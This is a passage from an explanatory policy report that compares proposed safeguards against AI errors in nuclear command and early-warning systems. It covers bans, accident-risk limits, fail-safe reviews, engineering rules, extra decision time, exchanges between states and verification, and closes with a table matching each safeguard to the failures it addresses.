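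This safeguard would remove a language model's advice about what an enemy intends, which is the hardest kind of output to check. It might do less about false alarms, because sensor analysis ranks only as moderate. Saltini warns that opaque image-recognition models would be dangerous in satellite analysis, so a high score for the model could offset the task's moderate score. But the scheme has no weights or cut-off yet, and two governments could score the same network differently.

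The moratorium would last until the models become "entirely interpretable" and their other technical risks are solved. No large network is close to meeting that standard, so in practice the moratorium would be indefinite. Interpretability is also a doubtful condition for ending it, because an interpretable model can still be unreliable. A measured error rate and an independent check on the output would be better reasons to allow a component into the system.

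Kimball proposes narrower bans, which would keep AI that assists early warning physically disconnected from launch systems and prevent AI-assisted software from selecting nuclear targets. A physical gap stops software from sending a launch order, but an officer could still believe a false warning and pass it on by telephone. The gap also doesn't fully protect against sabotage. Wehsener and colleagues point out that the Stuxnet attack reached Iran's uranium centrifuges even though they had no connection to outside networks.

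A ban on autonomous nuclear weapons might be the easiest safeguard to agree on. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, suggest that it may have to cover every vehicle able to carry either nuclear or conventional arms, so that states could not evade it by relabelling a drone as conventional. They believe no autonomous nuclear weapon is in service yet, although Russia is reportedly developing one, the Poseidon torpedo. They consider blanket bans on AI unlikely because states expect AI to give them an advantage.

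No nuclear-armed state has announced a moratorium. The commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", which does not rule out doing so later. None of these bans would have affected the false report about the Chinese ship in 2026, because the analyst was using a chatbot for ordinary intelligence work.

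### A numerical limit on accidents

A year after Saltini proposed the moratorium, Saltini and Pan (2024) argued in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* that both excluding certain kinds of AI and promising to keep a human in the loop can create a false sense of security. They propose that states instead agree on a result, such as keeping the risk of an accidental nuclear launch below 1 in 10 million a year, and that each state decide how to achieve it.

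The idea comes from civil nuclear power. American regulators once told reactor builders which safety features to install. After a large study of accident risks in 1975 and the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they increasingly calculated how likely each chain of failures was. By 1986 they had set a benchmark that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of a reactor's operation. The regulator illustrates this approach with a rule that a parachute must open above 5,000 feet, whether by a ripcord or an automatic device.

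For nuclear command, engineers would draw an event tree. It starts with an error, such as an AI system inventing a threat, and branches at each barrier that might stop it: a backup system corrects the data, or an operator checks the source. For one kind of error,

accidental launches per year = errors per year × chance that every barrier fails

Suppose a warning system raises one false alarm every ten years, and three independent barriers each miss 1 in 100.

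Launches per year: 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000001, or 1 in 10 million

The design only just meets the limit. Now suppose that in 1 per cent of false alarms, a single cause defeats all three barriers, perhaps because they all rely on the same merged picture.

Launches per year: 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000

The risk is now 10,000 times the limit, although nobody has changed the barriers. The calculation is therefore only as good as the estimate of common causes, the figure engineers know least about. The historical record is too short to supply that estimate. The world has gone about 80 years without an accidental nuclear launch, and by the 3 ÷ n rule this shows only that the rate was probably below about 4 per cent a year. Demonstrating a rate below 1 in 10 million a year in the same way would take 30 million years without a launch.

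The United States does have numerical limits for the weapons themselves. Since 1968 its standard for a warhead in normal conditions has been less than a one-in-a-billion chance of accidentally detonating over its lifetime. Engineers can burn, drop and crush a warhead's safety devices to see how they fail, but they have no comparable way to test a government in a crisis. Shanahan writes that no current model or simulation can capture the complexity of the whole command system during a crisis.

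Saltini and Pan concede that such methods handle human and organisational failures poorly, and that states may find they cannot calculate the risk with confidence. They think the attempt would still be worthwhile because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees. That seems right, since drawing the tree would force designers to look for a fault that defeats several barriers at once, even if the final number deserved little trust. It would help less against sabotage, because enemy attacks are not random. No state has announced a limit of this kind for its command network.

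### Fail-safe reviews

A government can also appoint independent experts to search its nuclear systems for ways a weapon might be used by accident, by mistake or without permission. The United States has done this at least twice. *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe* (Andreasen, 2024) reports that the Kirkpatrick Commission led to more than 50 changes in 1992. Congress required another review in the defence act for 2022, and the Pentagon said it would cover early warning and command as well as the weapons. *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews*, a page by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, which campaigned for the review, reports that it ended in 2024 and that Congress received a briefing. Outsiders cannot tell from this whether the reviewers examined trained networks.

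The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) calls for a new generation of reviews that take AI into account. It argues that three assumptions behind earlier reviews may no longer hold: that systems behave largely as their designers intended, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can test a technology adequately. It also points out that AI is entering intelligence, targeting and cyber operations, which all influence nuclear decisions from outside the command network.

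A review with that wider scope is one of the few proposals that could find the weakness behind the Chinese ship incident. Reviewers could trace a report from a chatbot to a commander and ask where someone would notice a mistake. They could also find two warning channels that share the same software. But like any certifier, they would struggle to predict how a network will behave in unusual conditions.

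The findings of such reviews would also go out of date quickly. The two American reviews ended 32 years apart. If the armed forces retrained a warning network every year, reviews on that schedule would examine one version in 32. A state would need a small permanent team to examine each significant update, and a full review every few years.

Reviews have a political advantage over most of the alternatives because a state can conduct one without negotiating with anyone. The Nuclear Threat Initiative has held workshops on the idea with officials and experts from China, France, Britain, India and Pakistan, but it names only the United States as having completed a review.

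### Engineering rules

Most of the technical measures come from older safety engineering. Saltini and Pan recommend defence in depth, or layering safeguards that are very unlikely to fail together. Participants in workshops held by Wehsener and colleagues wanted less dependence on single sources of data, tools to prove where data came from, and more expert teams that attack a system to find its flaws. Five rules would most directly address the failures of trained networks.

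The most valuable safeguard is a warning channel that runs without AI from at least one sensor to an officer's screen. Its software must not receive hints from the AI channel, or it could confirm the AI's mistake. Such a channel would expose a false attack produced by a network that merges sensor data, just as direct sensor feeds exposed false alarms in 1979 and 1980. It would not help with a real object that looks like a missile to every sensor, such as the Norwegian rocket. It would also cost money because the armed forces would have to maintain equipment and skills that they might otherwise give up.

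Buying from different suppliers protects against a faulty update or a saboteur inside one company. It protects less against ordinary errors, because models from different companies tend to make the same ones. A buyer can measure this before signing a contract. If two models are tested on the same 10,000 difficult scenes and each misjudges 100, independent errors would overlap on about one scene. An overlap of 20 would mean that both models fail together about 20 times as often, so the second adds much less protection than an independent model would.

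Saving every input, along with the exact version and settings of the network, would let engineers reproduce an error, which might prevent the next false alarm but can't prevent the first. The record should also label which parts of an intelligence report a machine wrote, and those labels should stay on the report when someone reformats it.

A network should also show its uncertainty in a form that an officer can use: how often alarms with the same score have been right, in how many tests, and whether the current scene resembles any of those tests. This safeguard is limited because networks, like the US Air Force's experimental missile-recognition program, are often overconfident in unfamiliar conditions, when an accurate figure matters most.

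Finally, crews need a way to carry on after switching the AI off. Su and colleagues note that large technology companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to build a so-called kill switch for dangerous models, and suggest something similar for nuclear systems. But if officers switch off their only warning system in a crisis, they can no longer see an attack coming, and they may suspect that the enemy caused the fault. The switch is safe only if a simpler system takes over at once and the crews have practised with it. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' workshop feared that people would lose such skills as they came to rely on machines. Crews should practise on separate equipment so that a drill cannot appear on live screens, as one did in 1979.

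NORAD adopted versions of some of these rules after its false alarms. No state has published equivalent rules for trained networks in nuclear command, though some may exist in secret.

### More time to decide

The Federation of American Scientists recommends that officials compare AI with changes in doctrine before installing it, because several methods can give leaders more time to decide and some may carry less risk. AI might save a president a few minutes, but a leader who decides not to launch under attack can take hours to choose a response.

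In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) wants nuclear-armed states to move away from plans for prompt counterattack. This is the only proposal that protects against false alarms from any cause, including unforeseen ones.

How much a state would lose by giving up launch under attack depends on which of its weapons would survive a strike. The United States has about 400 missiles in silos, but its submarines carry roughly twice as many warheads, so it could lose every silo and still retaliate. A state with few submarines at sea would give up much more. Supporters of launch under attack argue that the option protects the silos, because an enemy has little reason to fire at missiles that may be gone when its own arrive. Giving up the option could make such an attack slightly more tempting, but as long as a state keeps it, every serious false alarm carries some risk of a mistaken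 launch.

Governments can take intermediate steps. In 2013 President Obama told the Pentagon to look for ways to reduce the role of launch under attack in its planning while keeping the ability to do it. A government could also forbid a launch unless a channel without AI has confirmed the attack. France and India already have arrangements that make a hasty launch less likely.

Giving leaders more time would not prevent every accident. While they waited, they might still disperse missiles or bomb a radar because of a false warning, and the other side might respond.

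### Exchanges between nuclear-armed states

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971 to notify each other at once if their warning systems detected unidentified objects, or if there were signs of interference with those systems, where this could create a risk of nuclear war. In 2000, the United States and Russia agreed to build a joint centre where their officers would share data on missile launches, but it never opened. These agreements are a useful model for AI because neither side had to reveal how its warning system worked.

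Current proposals cover definitions, incidents and testing. Saltini suggests that each state list the uses of AI by its rivals that it fears most. This could correct some worst-case assumptions, such as a belief that the other side has connected its warning computers to its missiles. Su and colleagues propose hotlines for incidents involving AI, which they think could be particularly relevant for India and Pakistan. A call could cast doubt on a false warning, provided the leader receiving it believes the caller.

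Sharing details of past errors is harder. If a state admits that a certain arrangement of decoys confuses its software, an enemy can use that arrangement. The state could wait to disclose the error until engineers had fixed the problem, or describe the error without the conditions that caused it. Testing raises the same difficulty. Technical experts told Wehsener and colleagues that states could agree on common test standards without revealing sensitive methods. Saltini proposes a shared laboratory where states would attack one another's AI applications to find weaknesses. Governments are unlikely to submit their warning software, but they might submit commercial language models, which all of them can obtain and their analysts may already be using.

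The Arms Control Association, the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the European Leadership Network are trying to turn such ideas into a list of specific policies, which they call firebreaks. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* describes a plan to test the policies in tabletop exercises designed around American nuclear forces, then ask experts on other countries whether they would work there. In November 2026 the Arms Control Association's magazine published two articles on the subject. One, *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), argues that agreements between states must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. The other is about reducing the risks of AI in nuclear operations.

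Exchanges would mainly help with misunderstandings between states. They can't correct a fault in a state's own network, except by letting it learn from another state's experience. Nuclear-armed states have some of the necessary channels, such as the hotline between Washington and Moscow, but none has announced a channel for AI in nuclear command.

### Checking software that nobody may see

It is difficult to verify whether a nuclear command system uses AI. Satellite images can reveal the number of missile silos, but they cannot show whether a computer in a bunker is running a neural network. Engineers can also replace that network in minutes and restore the old one before an inspector arrives. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) lists recognising this difficulty as one of five principles for using AI in the nuclear field.

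Access is as much of a problem as the software. No state will let a rival examine its command system, because an inspector looking for AI would also learn how to disable the network. Even generous access might achieve little. If one of the roughly 200 systems in the American network contained a forbidden component and inspectors could examine ten at random, they would have about a 5 per cent chance of finding it, provided it had not been removed before the inspection.

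Cryptography offers a partial answer, which Wehsener and colleagues call zero-knowledge review. A state would publish a digital fingerprint of its network, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights. It would then run agreed tests and prove mathematically that the network with that fingerprint gave those answers, without disclosing the weights. A rival could be confident that such a network exists and passed the tests, but not that the state actually uses that network or that it uses no other AI. Such proofs therefore suit promises about testing much better than promises not to use AI.

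Supporters of unilateral measures reply that many safeguards do not need verification. A state that removes a cause of false alarms from its own network is safer whether or not its rival does the same. Andreasen makes this point about fail-safe reviews, which require no treaty. The Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *Failsafe Reviews* adds that such reviews can build confidence between rivals at a time when arms control is very hard to revive. Two states could agree to complete their own reviews by a certain date and describe the scope to each other, while keeping the findings secret.

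The argument is strong for safeguards that sacrifice little military advantage, such as logging inputs or labelling reports, but weaker if a state believes that restraint would leave it behind. A government that thinks AI can find enemy submarines will not give up that capability just because a rival has declared that it won't pursue it.

For those cases, states could limit things that others can observe. Su and colleagues point to the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, which set rules for how ships and aircraft behaved near each other without restricting what they carried. Similar rules could keep AI-guided drones away from missile submarines. States could also keep warheads in storage instead of on missiles, and inspectors could check that they do. This would slow a launch whatever software the state uses.

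Declarations remain useful even if nobody abroad can check them, because a government's own auditors and legislators can ask whether the armed forces follow a published rule. This domestic scrutiny is more useful in the United States, where Congress can demand a briefing, than in Russia or China.

### Diplomacy in late 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. The review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty then ended without an agreed outcome for the third time in a row. Russia told that conference that human judgement plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces, and the United States repeated its promise to keep a human in the loop, but neither explained how it does this in practice. Broader efforts on military AI have also stalled. According to Kimball, a series of international summits on responsible military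 AI lacks American, Russian and Chinese support.

Su and colleagues report that some officials from non-nuclear states feared a promise of human control would seem to legitimise human decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States left the promise out of its 2023 declaration on military AI when it was seeking wider support.

The prospects improved somewhat in November. Russia, China and the United States were discussing a mutual commitment to restrict AI in nuclear arsenals, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post. Vera Lavrentyeva (2026), retelling the Post's story for the Russian state outlet Vesti, wrote that officials had exchanged views for several weeks and saw AI in nuclear command as an area where they could agree. Both accounts rest on the Post's unnamed sources. That month, former senior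 American officials also met Chinese counterparts in Beijing to discuss preventing accidental nuclear use, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *NTI-Led Delegation Advances U.S.-China Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue in Beijing* (2026).

Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin were due to meet during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Beforehand, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026) argued that even an order to begin expert talks would be significant. In December the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) announced that the three countries would hold such talks. The talks are a smaller step than the commitment on AI that newspapers had described a month earlier.

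Governments may still find it easier to agree on AI than on warhead numbers. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania research centre Perry World House, argues that concern about AI safety has created momentum that traditional arms control lacks. A first agreement would probably cover machines that launch weapons by themselves, which no government says it wants. As the table shows, several other failures would need different safeguards.

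### Which safeguard addresses which failure

The ratings are judgements, since no state has published a test of these safeguards. "High" means a safeguard would probably stop most failures of that kind if a state applied it fully.

| Failure | Bars on AI | Accident limit | Fail-safe review | Engineering rules | More time | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software launches a weapon without an order | High | Some | High | Some | Low | Low |
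| An AI warning system reports a false attack | Some | Some | Some | High | High | Some |
| One fault defeats several checks | Some | Some | High | High | High | Low |
| A language model gives leaders bad advice | High | Low | Some | Low | Some | Low |
| An AI error reaches leaders in an ordinary intelligence report | Low | Low | Some | Some | Some | Low |
| An enemy corrupts the data or the model | Some | Low | Some | Some | High | Low |
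| A state misjudges how its rival uses AI | Low | Low | Low | Low | Some | Some |
| A conventional strike hits nuclear forces by mistake | Low | Low | Low | Some | Low | Some |
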